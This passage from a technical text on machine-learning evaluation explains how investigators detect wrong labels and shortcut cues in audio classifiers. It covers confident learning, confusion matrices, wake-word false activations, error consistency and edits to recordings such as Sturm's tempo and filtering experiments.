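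Northcutt and colleagues used this method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labeled as the broader class "projectile". They also proved that under certain conditions the method finds all the wrong labels and no others, even if the predicted probabilities are somewhat off. The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Pictures of missiles may often be labeled "projectile", for instance, but each must be equally likely to get that label.

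That assumption is doubtful for music. A disco song from 1984 is surely more likely to have a debatable label than one from 1977. A bigger problem for anyone studying cues is that the method treats the classifier's confidence as evidence against the label.

### A circular argument

The rule that flags excerpt C is almost the same as the definition of a confident error. In both cases, the classifier gives the wrong class a score as high as it usually gives to real members of that class. Confident learning assumes that the label is wrong, but the classifier could be wrong instead, as an investigator of shortcuts would suspect. The probabilities alone can't distinguish the two cases because they would look the same in both. If MAPsCAT's scores for "Mamma Mia" were converted into probabilities and Metal passed its threshold, confident learning would flag the song as a metal song with the wrong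 label.

The method can fail badly, as with the wind model from the bird example, which gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 for every clip with wind and 0.1 for every clip without. Of the 500 clips labeled "bird", 450 have wind, so the threshold for "bird" is (450 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1) / 500 = 0.82. The 50 windy clips without a bird all have a probability of 0.9, so the method flags them all. By the same arithmetic, it also flags all 50 bird clips without wind, even though all 100 labels are correct.

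Deleting flagged clips from a dataset can turn a partial confound into a complete one. In this example, the remaining 900 clips would have wind in every bird clip and in no others. The wind model would score 100% on them, and no recordings would be left that could reveal its reliance on wind.

Checking the labels with a second classifier helps only if it relies on different cues from the first. Two classifiers trained on the same data may well have learned the same shortcut, in which case their agreement is very weak evidence that the labels are correct.

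Telling a wrong label from a classifier's mistake requires evidence that doesn't come from a classifier. This usually means asking people, who should hear the recording without knowing which label the classifier gave. Sturm's listening test came close to this, because the volunteers saw both labels but didn't know which was the classifier's. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the label errors flagged by confident learning did not match the ones that people recognised. Confident learning is better suited to deciding which recordings people should check first than to deciding which labels to change.

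Human relabelling works best for questions of fact, such as whether a recording contains a cough, and is harder for genre. Craft, Wiggins and Crawford found little consensus among people who labelled the genre of the same music, although members of some groups labelled it in consistent ways. Relabelling by a single new listener may therefore replace one opinion with another. It is better to ask several people and record how many choose each genre. *Music Genre Classification Revisited* describes a proposal to weight a system's results by how ambiguous each piece is to people.

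If people check only the recordings that the classifier got wrong, correcting labels can turn errors into successes but not the reverse, so the measured accuracy can only go up. Some of the apparently correct answers will also match wrong labels. An investigator would most like to see the cases where one shortcut led to both the wrong label and the matching prediction, as might happen when an older classifier helped to label the data. A fair check therefore also includes a random sample of the recordings that the classifier apparently got right.

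## Confusions between classes that sound alike

An investigator can listen to a few dozen misclassified songs one at a time, but with thousands of errors it is more practical to first count which classes a system mixes up, and then look for what those classes have in common. This method comes from research on human hearing. In 1955 George Miller and Patricia Nicely played people 16 English consonants, each followed by the vowel "ah", through noise and frequency filters, and counted which consonants the listeners reported for each one. In noise, people often mixed up p, t and k but seldom heard any of them as b, d or g. The two groups differ in voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords, so the cue for voicing must have survived noise that masked the cues separating p from t.

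### Rows, columns and one-way errors

A confusion matrix usually has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted label. Suppose a test set has 900 recordings of cars and 100 of buses, and a classifier labels 45 cars as buses and 20 buses as cars. More cars are mislabelled, but a bus is four times as likely to be mislabelled. Row normalisation shows this by dividing each row by its total, which gives 5% for cars and 20% for buses.

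Row normalisation also hides how often a label is wrong. The classifier labelled 125 sounds "bus", of which 80 were buses and 45 were cars, so the label was wrong 36% of the time even though only 5% of cars received it. Someone looking for the cue behind "bus" should listen to all 125 sounds in that column, because the classifier accepted every one of them as a bus.

Many confusions run mostly one way. *CochlScene* (Jeong and Park, 2022) describes a collection of 76,115 ten-second clips, which 831 people recorded on their phones in 13 kinds of places, and a small network trained to name the place. Of the 592 test clips from crowded indoor spaces, the network labelled 166 correctly and 152 as "café", but it labelled only 34 of the 593 café clips "crowded indoor". The training data had nearly the same number of clips from each class, so class frequency can't explain the difference.

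Jeong and Park assume, without testing it, that café recordings contain sounds that other crowded rooms lack, such as a coffee grinder or an espresso machine. A café clip with an espresso machine is hard to mistake for anything else, which would explain why there were only 34 errors in that direction. A crowded room has voices but no distinctive sound, so nothing in the clip rules out a café.

This doesn't fully explain the 152 errors. In a hypothetical set of 100 clips of each kind, 60 café clips contain a coffee machine, while the other 40 café clips and all 100 crowded-room clips contain only voices. A classifier that weighed the evidence well would label all 140 voices-only clips "crowded indoor", because 100 of them are. It would make 40 errors, all on café clips, whereas the real network mistook crowded rooms for cafés. To make that mistake, the network has to treat voices as a sign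 of a café and fail to count the missing machine as evidence against one. Voices would then be a partial cue. Perhaps crowded rooms differ so much from one another that the network never learned a reliable sign for them.

Another possibility is that the network favoured the label "café" in general. The published precision and recall figures imply that it used "café" 728 times for 593 café clips, but "crowded indoor" only 396 times for 592 clips. Most of that gap comes from confusion between these two classes. Clips from the other eleven classes were wrongly labelled "café" and "crowded indoor" almost equally often, about 204 and 196 times. A general preference for "café" could still be hidden if those classes resemble crowded rooms more than cafés. Otherwise, the imbalance comes from something in the clips of crowded rooms, and the obvious next step is to listen to the 152 mislabelled ones.

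### Labels chosen by default

A system that recognises a siren but can't tell which vehicle it belongs to still has to give an answer. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Hear What Made That Sound?*, tested eleven systems on 2,242 clips of everyday sounds in 23 classes. Five were audio-language models that chose from a written list of the classes. The clips included about 100 each of police, ambulance and fire sirens, and 42 of other sirens.

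All five models did poorly at telling the sirens apart, but they tended to give different answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to answer "police", while Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to answer "ambulance". Kimi-Audio, a smaller open-weight model, labelled 98% of the police sirens and 86% of the fire sirens "ambulance".

Kimi-Audio tends to label police sirens as ambulances, but other models lean the other way on the same clips, so there is probably no acoustic feature that makes a police siren sound like an ambulance. The sirens are similar enough to be confused, and each model's choice between them then depends on a bias it learned in training, possibly from text. Row normalisation can make this bias look like skill. Even if Kimi-Audio labelled every ambulance correctly, it would also give that label to about 184 police and fire sirens, so "ambulance"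 would be correct at most about 35% of the time.

Four of the five models almost never identified wireless doorbells, and mostly called them mechanical or digital doorbells instead. All five also labelled some of them "appliance alarm", from 11% to 35% depending on the model. Abdoli and colleagues think the models made this second error because a wireless chime resembles an electronic beep. They didn't measure the resemblance, but the explanation is more plausible here than for the sirens, because all five models made the same error. Four of the five are Gemini models and may share training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five unrelated models would be.

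Some confusions result from the labels a classifier can use, not the cues it relies on. Four of the other systems were sound taggers limited to the labels of AudioSet, a large collection of labelled clips, and the researchers translated these labels into their own classes. AudioSet has one label for all doorbells, so no tagger could get credit for identifying the type of doorbell, whatever cues it had picked up. The best tagger's average F1 score fell from 87.3% on 11 broad categories to 38.0% on the 23 fine ones, and the scoring made some of that drop unavoidable.

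Confidence didn't help distinguish a default answer from a real resemblance in these models. A second language model judged the wording of the Gemini models' explanations and rated 92% to 100% of their wrong answers as confident.

### How much acoustic similarity explains

If classifiers confuse sounds because the sounds are alike, it should be possible to predict the confusions by measuring the sounds before training. Chowdhury, Samui and Saha (2026), in *SincDPNet*, tried this with 21,387 short clips from five bathrooms. The seven classes were flushing, showering, two kinds of tap, doors, walkers or crutches, and everything else. They wanted to follow the routines of older people living alone without using a camera.

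They described each class by several measurements of its spectrum and treated each measurement as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each pair of classes, the Bhattacharyya coefficient then gives the overlap between the two curves:

BC = exp(−¼ ln[¼(σ₁²/σ₂² + σ₂²/σ₁² + 2)] − ¼(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(σ₁² + σ₂²))

Identical curves have a coefficient of 1. If the two spreads are equal, the logarithm is zero and only the distance between the means matters. The coefficient is then 0.61 for means two standard deviations apart and 0.14 for means four standard deviations apart. The researchers averaged the coefficient over the measurements to get one overlap per pair.

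They then trained a network with only 2,848 parameters on three of the bathrooms and tested it on another. The rank correlation between overlap and confusion was 0.39, where 1 would mean that confusion always rose with overlap. Similar sounds tended to be confused more often, but the relationship is weak, and with only 21 pairs among the seven classes, it could well be due to chance.

Chowdhury and colleagues also gave each class a difficulty score, which combined its overlap with other classes, its internal variety, its share of silence and two other properties. The score didn't predict which classes the network would get wrong (the correlation was −0.07), and changing the weights of the five properties didn't produce a stable positive correlation.

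Overlap is the same in both directions, so a score like this can suggest that two classes will be confused but not which one will be mislabelled more often. That depends on where the classifier places the boundary between them. The network recognised 77.0% of the bathroom taps, for example, but only 8.2% of the basin taps, and it labelled 55.7% of the basin taps "bathroom tap".

The confusion between doors and walkers was even more lopsided. The network labelled 67.7% of door clips "walker/crutch" and only 1.0% of walker clips "door". Both sounds are short impacts, but a walker usually makes several in a row. The researchers point out that a single impact cut from such a series can resemble a door, but that would cause walkers to be labelled as doors, and the errors mostly went the other way. The network seems more likely to have treated almost any impact as a sign of a walker, much as the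 scene classifier may have treated voices as a sign of a café. The door class also includes knocking, which is repeated like the impacts of a walker. Since the test used a single bathroom, its door may also have sounded unlike the doors in the training data.

A larger version of the network, with 14,040 parameters, recognised 69.0% of the doors, up from 24.9%, and 85.2% of the basin taps. The recordings were the same, so they must have contained enough information to separate most of these sounds, and much of the confusion arose because the smaller network failed to use it.

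Another way to judge the role of similarity is to have people review the errors. Anastasopoulou, Torrey and colleagues (2024) did this in *Heterogeneous Sound Classification with the Broad Sound Taxonomy and Dataset* for a classifier that sorted 920 sounds into 23 broad classes, such as types of music, speech and sound effects. They attributed 60 of its 220 errors (27%) to one sound resembling another, and 89 to sounds that fall between two classes, which a person might also find hard to classify. Most of the rest involved sounds from the same source that belong to different classes, or mixtures in which one source drowned out the others.

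That classifier used features from CLAP, a model trained to match sounds with written descriptions. With three other sets of features, which carry less information about what a sound means, resemblance accounted for 43% to 54% of errors. How often a classifier confuses similar sounds therefore depends heavily on how it represents them. However, the reviewers knew the right and wrong labels when they chose an explanation, and people easily hear a resemblance once it has been suggested.

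### Bangs, pops and nearly the right word

A classifier's errors on similar sounds are especially revealing when it has never been trained to reject those sounds. In *Data Collection, Modeling, and Classification for Gunshot and Gunshot-like Audio Events*, Singh, Zhuang and Pawani (2021) trained a network on ten city sounds, including gunshots, sirens, jackhammers and barking dogs. When they gave it recordings of plastic bags being popped, it labelled 75% of them as gunshots.

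The result shows that the network could label a sound a gunshot using only features that a popping plastic bag also has. It doesn't prove that the pops closely matched the gunshot class, because the network had no "bag pop" class, so any answer would have been wrong, and few of its other classes resembled a single bang. A sudden burst of energy is a real but partial cue to a gunshot, and it may have been enough to identify gunshots among the original ten classes. People also confuse the two sounds. The paper mentions students who survived a school shooting and had at first mistaken the shots for popping bags.

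The researchers next trained a network on 374 gunshots and 374 pops. On 100 new clips, the better version wrongly labelled 2 of 57 pops as gunshots and missed 4 of 43 gunshots. This is a big improvement, but the test has a serious confound. The gunshots came from an existing collection, while the researchers recorded the pops themselves, so the network could have learned to tell the two sources of recordings apart. They also recorded most pops with more than one microphone, at different distances, so the random split could have put one recording of a pop in the training data and another in the test.

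In *Measurements, Analysis, Classification, and Detection of Gunshot and Gunshot-like Sounds*, Singh and Zhuang (2022) compared gunshots with nine kinds of similar sounds. On the two measurements they used, bag pops were the closest to gunshots, at an average distance of 0.28. Knocks and slamming doors came next at 0.70, and clapping was the farthest at 1.57. A detector trained with all nine kinds mistook 2.5% of these sounds for gunshots.

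That rate came from a test with equal numbers of gunshots and other sounds, but a city has far more harmless bangs than gunshots. If 10 bangs in 1,000 were gunshots, a 2.5% error rate on the other 990 would produce about 25 false alarms, so most alerts would be false. The detector might also give false alarms for a tenth kind of bang that nobody had thought to include.

The paper concludes that the detector relies mainly on very low frequencies, because the most useful measurements had low numbers. This seems to be a misreading. The measurements were mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), whose numbers don't correspond to frequency bands. Each coefficient is calculated from all the bands, and the low-numbered ones describe the overall level and broad shape of the spectrum. The finding therefore suggests that broad spectral shape helps to identify a gunshot, but it doesn't show that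 low frequencies matter most.

Smart speakers make similar errors with speech. They listen constantly for a wake word such as "Alexa" and send audio to the company's servers only after detecting it. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, played television shows, news and speech datasets to 11 speakers in a soundproof room, with light sensors on the speakers to record when they activated. Speakers activated on "a lesson" instead of "Alexa", "commuter" instead of "Computer", and "a city" instead of "Hey Siri".

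| Wake word | False activations in 13 days of English audio |
|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 |
| Alexa | 100 |
| Computer | 80 |
| Amazon | 67 |
| Echo | 43 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 23 |
| Hey Siri | 9 |

Some totals in the paper's text are slightly lower because they leave out a set of dinner-party recordings. Each company also chooses the score needed to wake its speaker, so the counts don't rank how good the cues are. On an older Amazon Echo that Schönherr and colleagues took apart, a score above 0.57 woke the device, but the cut-off dropped to 0.43 while it was playing music. A similar-sounding phrase that scored 0.5 would therefore wake the device by mistake only while music was playing.

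The errors were fairly repeatable. When the researchers replayed each phrase ten times, about three quarters of those that had triggered the Amazon and Google speakers did so again at least four times. Six hours of environmental noise without speech triggered none of the speakers, although a car horn in *The Simpsons* set off "Alexa". This suggests that the detectors respond to sequences of speech sounds and accept one that only partly matches the wake word.

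The Levenshtein distance measures how nearly right a match is by counting the items one has to add, remove or swap to turn one sequence into another. Removing the p sound turns "computer" into "commuter", a distance of 1. Removing the k sound from "Alexa" and adding an n at the end gives "a lesson", a distance of 2. Schönherr and colleagues found that the distance predicted false activations better when some changes of sound counted for more than others. They used this weighted distance to choose new phrases, had a computer speak them, and found some that woke each of the speakers. This is stronger evidence than an explanation made after the fact, because the suspected cue predicted errors that nobody had observed yet.

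The speaker manufacturers also check activations on their servers with a larger speech recogniser. It rejected about half of the false activations overall, and all but 8 of 197 for Cortana. In the rejected cases, the sound contained enough information to reject the phrase, but the small detector in the speaker didn't use it.

### What people confuse

People and machines sometimes confuse the same classes. *Acoustic Scene Classification* (Barchiesi, Giannoulis and colleagues, 2014) reports a contest in which programs identified ten kinds of places from recordings. Fifty volunteers who did the same task had a median accuracy of 75%, about the same as the best program. The volunteers often confused parks with quiet streets, and underground trains with underground stations, and the same confusions were common in the majority vote of the programs.

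Barchiesi and colleagues think it more likely that these places contain similar sounds, which would confuse any listener, and they explicitly decline to conclude that the programs had learned to listen as people do. The results for individual recordings also differed from those for classes. Every recording the volunteers heard was identified correctly by at least some of them, while some recordings were misidentified by every program. This comparison is rough because the volunteers and the programs were tested on different recordings from the same collection.

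A confusion matrix can't settle this, because it adds up errors without keeping track of which recordings caused them. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, propose comparing two listeners, human or machine, recording by recording. Their measure, error consistency, starts with the observed agreement, which is the share of recordings that both get right or both get wrong. It then corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

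κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the listeners' accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For two listeners who are each right 90% of the time, that is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 90% of the recordings, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44.

With 100 recordings, each of these listeners makes 10 errors. An agreement of 0.90 means that they share 5 errors, compared with 1 expected by chance. With so few errors, each additional shared error adds 0.11 to κ, so two or three recordings can change the result a lot.

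The wind model and the bird model from the earlier example have identical confusion matrices on average, but κ shows that their errors are unrelated. They share only about 10 errors in 1,000 clips, as many as chance predicts, so κ is zero, as one would expect from systems that use different cues.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to pictures. Image-recognition networks made very similar errors to one another, even more similar than people's errors were to one another. Between networks and people, κ was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They argue that a κ of zero means that two systems use different strategies, but this holds only if the errors are systematic. Two copies of the bird model that err at random on different clips would also have a κ of zero, even though both respond to birdsong. Knowing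 how consistent people are with one another therefore helps in judging how consistent a machine is with people.

A high κ is even harder to interpret. It doesn't depend on which wrong answer each listener gave, so if one system labels a disco song as blues and another labels it as rock, they count as agreeing. Wrong reference labels can also raise κ. If 5 of the 100 recordings in the example had the wrong label, two good listeners would both be marked wrong on those 5, which could account for all their shared errors.

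A person and a program can make the same errors while relying on different cues, even when the labels are right. A person might confuse a park with a quiet street because both have birds and footsteps, while a program confuses them because both are quiet. If the quiet recordings are also the ones with birds and footsteps, both will make errors on the same recordings. Miller and Nicely could connect confusions to cues because they controlled the noise and the frequencies that reached their listeners. To separate the effect of birds from that of low volume, someone would have to turn up the volume and leave the birds in.

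## Altering a recording to test a suspected cue

An intervention is a deliberate change to one property of a recording with the rest held fixed as far as possible, such as turning up the volume of a quiet park recording while leaving the birds in. An investigator can use a classifier's errors to decide which property to change. If a bird classifier keeps labelling windy clips "bird", the investigator can remove the wind from those clips and see whether the label changes, then add wind to calm clips without birds and see whether the label appears. Both edits would change the label every time for the wind model from the earlier example, and neither would change it for the bird model.

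If removing the wind from a recording changes the label, the classifier responds to wind or to something else the edit altered, such as low rumble. If the label stays the same, wind may still be a cue. For example, a classifier that accepts either wind or birdsong as a sign of a bird will still label a clip "bird" if the edit removes the wind but leaves the birdsong. Windy clips wrongly labeled "bird" are useful for this test because they contain no birdsong that could preserve the label.

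### One song, ten genres

The 2012 study in which Sturm retrained two genre systems also includes an early experiment of this kind. People can recognise a song's genre on AM or FM radio, although the two sound quite different. Sturm reasoned that a system that recognises genre should also cope with changes in the balance of frequencies. He took 30 seconds of "Big Balls in Cowtown", a Western Swing song by Bob Wills and the Texas Playboys, and split the sound between 110 Hz and about 9 kHz into 94 frequency bands. He could switch each band on or off before recombining the bands with everything below 110 Hz.

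AdaBFFs and SRCAM both correctly labelled the original song Country. By filtering it in different ways, Sturm got AdaBFFs to give it each of the ten genre labels and SRCAM to give it eight of them. Many of these filters barely changed the sound. With most of the bands still on, AdaBFFs labelled the song Disco, Pop, Reggae or Rock, depending on the filter, and SRCAM labelled it Disco, Jazz, Pop or Reggae. Songs by Megadeth and Bell Biv DeVoe gave similar results.

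This is good evidence that spectral balance affected both systems. It is weaker evidence about the errors they made on unfiltered music, such as labelling "Funkytown" as Reggae, because Sturm was looking for filters that worked. With 94 switches there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible filters, so it isn't very surprising that some of them produced "Metal". A stricter test would choose the filter in advance, for example by giving every disco song the average spectral balance of reggae and counting how many are then labelled Reggae.

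### Raising and lowering a score

Sturm (2014), in *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"*, developed the idea into a general test. The investigator picks a kind of change that listeners consider irrelevant to the label, such as mild filtering for genre or a slightly different tempo for rhythm. The investigator then tries versions of this change on each recording the system labels correctly until it makes a mistake, to lower its score, or on each recording it mislabels until it gets the label right, to raise its score. If slight changes of tempo can reduce a rhythm classifier's score to chance, the classifier can't be relying on rhythm alone, because the rhythm is still there.

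Sturm tested three systems. One sorted music into seven rhythms with 88% accuracy, but slight tempo changes reduced its accuracy to chance. Sturm compares the procedure to blindfolding the horse Clever Hans.

A lower score is weak evidence by itself because almost any change might damage a recording. A higher score is less likely to result from damage, but it could result from luck. If a system picked one of seven labels at random after each edit, trying 12 edits per recording would produce the right label at least once for 84% of the recordings. One therefore has to check whether the successful edits have anything in common.

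### The ballroom classifier

In his 2016 study, Sturm examined a similar rhythm system in much more detail. The dataset contained 698 half-minute excerpts from a website about ballroom dancing, in seven classes: cha cha, jive, quickstep, rumba, samba, tango and waltz. Its creators wanted systems to learn the repeated rhythmic patterns of each dance. Sturm trained a deep neural network on 492 of the recordings and tested it on the other 206, of which it got 190 right.

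Before editing anything, Sturm worked out what the system could respond to. Its software compares each ten-second stretch of sound with delayed copies of itself and records the delays, up to four seconds, at which the sound repeats. The network receives only these measurements, which contain hardly any information about melody or instruments. The system therefore can't recognise a tango by its bandoneon, even though that instrument occurs in no other class. For the same reason, Sturm expected changes of pitch to have little effect.

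He used the same program to change pitch and tempo independently, in steps of 1%. Pitch shifts of up to 16% hardly affected the results. But by stretching or compressing each recording in time by at most 5% or 6%, he could lower the accuracy to chance (14.3%) or raise it to 100%. A 5% stretch adds only a second and a half to a 30-second recording.

The edits that corrected the 16 errors moved the tempo toward the median for the right dance, while those that made the 190 correct answers wrong moved it away, a pattern that chance wouldn't produce. For the cha cha recordings, an average increase of 3.7 beats per minute was enough to change the label, usually to Tango.

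To test speed alone, Sturm next made 200 artificial recordings, each repeating one short burst of noise at a steady rate between 50 and 260 bursts per minute. The system gave many of them a dance label with high confidence. The rates it labelled as a given dance mostly matched that dance's tempo in the training data, or half or double that tempo. He then stressed every second, third or fourth burst. Most labels stayed the same, and stressing every third burst did not make the system more likely to choose Waltz, even though a waltz has three beats to the bar.

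Sturm predicted from these results that he could get any label for any recording by changing its tempo, which was only partly true. When he stretched recordings to between 129 and 130.5 beats per minute, the system labelled every cha cha, jive and tango in the test set as Tango. Between 95 and 96.5 beats per minute, it labelled every cha cha, rumba and tango as Rumba. But he found no tempo at which all 206 recordings got the same label, so the system must also respond to something besides tempo.

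### How far tempo alone can go

Sturm also built a classifier that uses only tempo. It gives each new recording the label of the training recording with the closest tempo. At first it confused several pairs of dances that the network could tell apart. He then doubled the tempos of some dances and halved those of others, and the classifier did about as well as the network. Sturm's *Revisiting Priorities* (2016) gives scores of 93.6% for a tempo classifier and 91.4% for the network.

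The official tempos for dance competitions make it clear why this adjustment works so well:

| Dance | Official beats per minute | Sturm's factor | Adjusted beats per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samba | 100–104 | ½ | 50–52 |
| Jive | 168–176 | ½ | 84–88 |
| Quickstep | 200–208 | ½ | 100–104 |
| Tango | 124–132 | 1 | 124–132 |
| Waltz | 84–90 | 2 | 168–180 |
| Viennese waltz | 174–180 | 1 | 174–180 |
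| Rumba | 100–108 | 2 | 200–216 |
| Cha cha | 120–128 | 2 | 240–256 |

Before the adjustment, samba overlaps with rumba, cha cha with tango, and jive with Viennese waltz. Afterward, only the two kinds of waltz overlap, and they have the same label in this dataset. But choosing the factor requires knowing the dance, which is what the classifier is supposed to identify, so the adjusted score overstates what tempo alone can do.

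A real system would need a second cue to decide when to double or halve the tempo. The network seems to have found one, though Sturm couldn't say what it was. In the noise experiment, for instance, it applied the labels Cha cha and Rumba at double the usual tempos of those dances.

Another experiment suggests a second cue. Sturm generated 6,020 random drum patterns with instruments typical of jive, all at official jive tempos. The system labelled 447 of them with maximum confidence, but it labelled only 128 of these Jive, along with 122 Waltz and 79 Tango. Tempo could explain the Waltz labels, since Viennese waltz has nearly the same tempo as jive, but it doesn't explain the Tango labels, since tango is much slower.

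### Why tempo is a partial cue

Tempo is not a spurious cue like wind, because dancers need music at a suitable speed. It is only a partial cue, though, since it can't separate dances that share a tempo, such as samba and rumba. Sturm objects to the argument that a system should use tempo if it helps, because this changes the task after seeing the results. The dataset was meant for learning rhythmic patterns, and the same pattern can be played faster or slower. He also points out that the official tempos determine which music a competition may use but don't define the dances, and that several recordings in the dataset break the rules.

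The objection is persuasive for this system because it relied so heavily on tempo. A cha cha played four beats per minute faster is still a cha cha, and a classifier that also recognised the rhythm would still label it as one. But recognising rhythm doesn't raise accuracy on this dataset very much. Sturm imagines a system that recognises the "oom-pah-pah" of a waltz perfectly and guesses at everything else. It would score only 28.5%, although it would be the only one of the three systems that had learned any of the intended patterns.

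But sensitivity to tempo changes doesn't prove that tempo is the cue. In *¿El Caballo Viejo?*, Sturm, Kereliuk and Larsen tested a similar system on a collection of Latin music in which tempo and genre don't seem to be strongly related. Tempo changes of at most 6% again greatly raised or lowered its accuracy. Stretching a recording also lengthens every note, drum hit and pause, so the system may have relied on one of these durations instead.

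### Sounds too low to hear

Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2016), in *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, studied genre systems that use scattering coefficients, the same kind of measurement as MAPsCAT. They traced how the software computes these features and found that some of them measure energy below 20 Hz, a cue that people can't hear.

To test whether the systems relied on sound below 20 Hz, researchers filtered the GTZAN test recordings to reduce everything below that frequency by at least 30 decibels, which leaves at most a thousandth of the energy in that range. They couldn't hear any difference, but the accuracy of the simplest scattering system fell from 79.2% to 31.6%, and four more elaborate ones lost between 19 and 37 percentage points.

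A simple decision tree that used only the 12 inaudible features from the simplest system reached 60.4% accuracy, almost matching the best system in the 2002 paper that introduced GTZAN. But its accuracy fell to 22.5% when the researchers removed repeated and distorted excerpts and made sure no artist appeared in both the training and test data. The inaudible sound therefore probably reflects the artist or the recording more than the genre. It might come from the recording equipment, for example.

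The large drop after filtering may exaggerate how much the systems relied on this sound. With artists separated, the inaudible features were of little use on their own, yet the simplest system's score still fell by more than 32 percentage points when that sound was filtered out. One possible reason is that the features are logarithms of energy. When a band loses nearly all its energy, its feature takes a very low value rather than a neutral one, and that value may be outside the range of the training data. The classifier compares each new recording with stored training examples, and an example's influence falls steeply with distance. A filtered recording may have been too far from all of them for the comparison to work.

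### Searching for the frequencies that matter

Each of these experiments tested a property that someone already suspected. FreqReX, a tool that Kelly and Chockler (2026) describe in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, searches for important frequencies without a prior guess. It uses the Fourier transform, which represents a recording as a sum of steady tones (about 240,000 for a typical GTZAN excerpt). The tool removes or changes some of the tones, converts the result back into sound and checks the classifier's answer. It doesn't need access to the classifier's internals.

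FreqReX looks for three sets of frequencies:

- A *sufficient* set produces the original label when everything else is gone, and no smaller part of it does.
- A *necessary* set also produces the label by itself, but removing it from the original recording changes the label.
- A *complete* set meets both conditions and also reproduces the classifier's original score.

Testing every possible set would take far too long, so the tool searches approximately. It divides the frequencies into groups, tests the classifier on different combinations of groups, and splits the groups that matter into smaller ones. Each frequency gets a "responsibility" of 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it, or zero if no sufficient set contains it. The tool repeats the search until these values stabilize.

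The tool then starts from silence and adds frequencies in order of responsibility. The label can appear and then disappear as more frequencies are added, so the tool waits until the label has stayed the same for several steps. The frequencies added by then form the sufficient set. The tool keeps adding frequencies until removing them all from the original recording would change the label, which gives the necessary set. It then continues until the score matches the original's to two decimal places.

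Kelly and Chockler tested five genre classifiers on GTZAN and three emotion classifiers on recordings of singing. For many labels, the classifiers needed very little of the sound. One needed on average only 0.11% of the frequencies to label a hip hop excerpt correctly, although rock excerpts required between 10% and 40%, depending on the classifier.

The researchers then changed the strength of the frequencies most responsible for the label. Their main result is that changing one frequency out of 240,000 altered the label 58% of the time. This matches the result for the genre classifier whose labels were easiest to change this way, while the figures for the others range from 18% to 48%. In the text, one of these figures is a share of the successful attempts, which could involve up to 1,000 frequencies, not of all recordings. If all the figures were calculated this way, changing one frequency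 was enough for about 46% of recordings with the easiest genre classifier and 9% with the most resistant.

Altering one frequency in 240,000 isn't necessarily a small change either. Each tone lasts for the whole excerpt, so making one much stronger adds a constant hum or whistle. Kelly and Chockler looked for the weakest change that worked, and some of their edits are practically inaudible. Saving the result as an ordinary sound file removes many of the edits, because the format rounds the numbers.

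Sufficient sets can be hard to interpret. Two of the classifiers, based on models called Whisper and Wav2Vec2, needed at most 0.2% of the frequencies to label classical music correctly. But when the researchers removed the necessary frequencies from recordings, these two classifiers labelled what was left "classical" more often than anything else. Perhaps "classical" is their default label for sparse sound. The few frequencies that suffice for it would then reveal little about how the classifiers recognise classical music. One could check by keeping an equally small random set of frequencies and seeing whether the label is still "classical".

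### When the edited recording is unlike any real one

The main objection to all these experiments is that an altered recording may be unlike anything in the training data. Classifiers often label unfamiliar sounds with high confidence, so the label may change only because the edit made the recording unfamiliar.

Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, show how serious this problem can be. They used the internal workings of a genre network to calculate which slight changes to a recording would most increase the score for a label of their choice. They tried to make the network give each of ten songs every GTZAN label, and in all but one case it did so with a confidence of at least 0.9. On average, the changes had about one five-hundredth of the music's energy. They were audible, but the melody, rhythm, lyrics and instruments stayed the same.

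Attacks that slightly change a recording work because it consists of a great many numbers. Changing any one of them slightly has almost no effect on the classifier's score, but the effects add up if every change pushes the score in the same direction. The combined change doesn't correspond to a nameable property, such as tempo or loudness. Sturm and Flexer (2023), in *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research*, write that such attacks can reveal what a system relies on. They can do this when the edit changes a property that one can describe, but otherwise they mainly show that the system is fragile.

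Kelly and Chockler argue that their edits are less unnatural than covering part of a photograph, because absence is a natural neutral value for sound. This argument is reasonable when the tool removes a few frequencies, but much less convincing when it removes 99.9% of them.

One way to check whether the strangeness of an edited recording explains a result is to make a sham edit, which processes the recording similarly but leaves the suspected cue alone. Suppose removing wind changes the label of 60 out of 100 clips, and removing the same amount of energy from frequencies without wind changes 15. Only the difference of 45 clips is evidence that the classifier relies on wind. With speech, if the original edit silences a pause, the sham edit might silence an equally long stretch elsewhere.

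The pitch shifts in the ballroom study served as a control for processing damage. They were made with the same program as the tempo changes and were up to three times as large, but had little effect, so processing damage probably doesn't explain the tempo results. The study of inaudible sound lacked a comparable control. Reducing a narrow audible band by the same 30 decibels would have shown how much accuracy the systems lose when any band goes nearly silent.

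Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, made a related comparison with newer classifiers of environmental sounds, spoken words and musical instruments. They multiplied each frequency band by a constant and limited how far the constants could be from 1. Filters calculated from the classifier's internals generally fooled it more often than equally strong filters found by random search, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. The results also show that the weakness Sturm found in 2012 is not limited to older systems.

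Another check is to change the property in small steps. If tempo is the cue, the label should change near the tempos that separate one dance from another, whereas damage from processing should get worse as the edit gets stronger. The two explanations are especially easy to separate for tuning, the exact pitch to which musicians set their instruments. Qin and Lerch (2019), in *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, used pitch shifts to show that a genre classifier can depend on tuning. A shift of half a semitone puts the music out of tune with ordinary recordings, but a full semitone puts it back in tune. If tuning is the cue, accuracy should therefore fall and then recover, which damage from processing would not explain.

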